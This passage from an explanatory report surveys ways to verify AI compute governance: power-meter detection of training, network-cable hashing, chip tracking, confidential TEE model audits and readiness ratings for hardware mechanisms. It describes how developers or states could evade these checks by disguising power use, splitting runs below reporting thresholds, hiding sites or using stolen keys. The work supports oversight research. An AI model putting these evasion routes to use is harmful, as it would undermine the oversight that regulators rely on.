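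Meters may be better at detecting that training is happening at all. A large training run alternates about once a second between heavy calculation and lighter communication, so its power use pulses. In simulations by Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026), a meter that took two readings a second caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise, which varied the work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing for the same result. However, other equipment whose power use pulses similarly also triggers the alarm, and the method has not yet been tested on power data from a real training cluster.

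Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre through its network cables. The treaty partner can later demand the data behind any hash. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of every message sent to the treaty partner, so the developer can confirm that only hashes get out. Neither side has to trust the other's processors. The device would not stop a secret training run inside the building, but it would make it hard for the developer to get the finished model out through the monitored cables. It is still a design, and it depends on guards or cameras to ensure there are no other cables.

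### Chips missing from the register

None of these methods finds undeclared clusters. To help detect them, Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, to check that large numbers are not disappearing. They also propose using whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that investigators could trace all but about a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. The research group Epoch AI had already traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them.

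Satellites can usually detect a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, because it needs about 10 megawatts and unusually large cooling equipment for its size. A site with 1,000 can look like a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit inside a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out the existence of a site with even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner is actively hiding it. The 10,000 figure for satellites rests on one study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

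A hidden site of 10,000 H100s would be a serious gap in verification. If each chip averaged 400 trillion operations per second, the site would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more computation than that poses systemic risk.

Electricity records could help verify rules on AI development, since large training sites use a lot of power. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines how tightly national grid accounts could limit undeclared training, but it leaves out sites that generate their own power.

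### Testing a secret model with secret questions

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a working solution to a smaller part of the problem. A developer wants to keep its model secret, and an auditor wants to keep its test questions secret, partly so that the developer can't prepare the model for them.

In one design, the developer encrypts the weights to a key held inside an attested TEE, and the auditor does the same with the test program and questions. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that ties the overall result to hashes of the model, the program and the questions. The statement goes into a transparency log. When the developer later serves the model to the public, it runs in a TEE that loads only a model with the audited hash. This TEE can also sign each answer, so users can tell that it came from the audited model.

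The team tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in one of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and responses to toxic messages. Nitro Enclaves had no GPU and little memory, so the team compressed the model to 4 bits per weight.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | General knowledge score |
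|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| L40S GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues summarise the cost as 2.2 times that of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The 21.7 in fact compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside the enclave. By their own prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU:

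5.80 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 48

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. The enclave is slower mostly because it lacks a GPU, not because of its protection. Allen and colleagues put the overhead of a confidential GPU below 7% for a Llama model of the same size, so an audit today should take far less time.

The signed statement proves that a model with a particular hash got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the test measures danger or that the developer trained the model as it claimed. The design also lets a developer prove that a compressed model came from the full one and offer the compressed model's audit as an approximation of the full model's. That is risky because the two models can behave differently, as the scores suggest.

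Everyone also has to trust Amazon, which makes the TEE and runs the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several manufacturers' TEEs. This would make the result harder to fake but the secrets less safe, because a flaw in any one of the TEEs could leak them.

Later work extends the idea to TEEs that include a GPU. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), each participant checks the attestation before sending any data, so nobody has to rely on another participant's check.

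### Ratings for 20 mechanisms

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on AI computing. Some have more than one rating because they have easier and harder versions.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A product or functional prototype exists | Cloud billing records, site inspections, export controls |
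| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registers, location checks by software, attestation with commercial TEEs |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Proof of what a TEE computed, proof of training, counting operations on the chip, off-switches |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Training runs that need several governments' cryptographic approval |

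Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least ready. Similarly, *Beyond Training* (2026) rates certificates for a model's individual answers as "requires R&D" and finds no vendor that sells them.

Ansari's taxonomy bases its rating partly on an outdated claim, that confidential computing on GPUs does not support work spread over several of them. NVIDIA's products already protected eight GPUs in one server, so a TEE can now hold a much larger model than the taxonomy assumes. The rating still fits large training runs, which use many servers, but it is too pessimistic for tests of a finished model on one server. *Attestable Audits* had already produced a prototype of such a test.

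Ansari also sets out objections to the whole approach. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing that a dangerous model needs, and adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it. A developer could also split a large run into pieces, such as dividing 5.8 × 10²³ operations into 58 jobs of 10²² each, all below a reporting threshold. Workload certificates would help expose this if every piece ran on declared chips and the same checker received all the certificates, because the model that one job produced would appear as the starting model of the next.

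Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to be physically tamper-proof, as long as cheating costs commercial firms more than compliance and tampering by a state leaves evidence that inspectors can find. Ansari considers it implausible that even a state could alter thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a back door added during design or manufacturing. But Ansari underrates the risk from stolen keys, since one key can be enough to impersonate many machines.

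The political objections may be harder to overcome. Ansari expects states that import chips to resist remote shutdown, and finds no detailed design for sharing control over it among several governments.

### What could work now

| Part of the scheme | State in late 2026 | New hardware | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential test of a declared model on one server | Works | None | To guard the server if its owner might cheat |
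| Trusted cluster | Proposed | Existing chips in a specially secured building | Guards from both sides |
| Workload certificates for large training runs | Limited open-source version, main software problem unsolved | Probably more secure chips | Random checks for tampering |
| Network taps and power meters | Designs and simulations | Add-on devices | To install and check them |
| Search for hidden clusters | Works for many large sites | None | Site visits, interviews and intelligence work |

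The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Rival states would find such a test more convincing if it ran on a trusted cluster rather than on the developer's own server.

Certificates that can withstand a hostile state are much further away. Baker and colleagues warn that chip makers tend to put speed before security and that owners often cannot repair flaws in the hardware. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust the chip, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies their overhead as the main problem.

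Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began in January 2027, they would be in place between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. A treaty signed before then would have to rely mainly on people to verify compliance.

Site inspections, protected whistleblowing and staff interviews need little new technology. A large project is hard to keep secret because many people work on it. Google DeepMind, for example, listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues caution that a state could use a small, closely watched team, and that automation may leave fewer people who know enough to report a violation.

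*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that governments use export controls to test verification methods, such as location checks and video inspections, before a treaty depends on them. The tests would need to include chip owners who are trying to deceive the inspectors.
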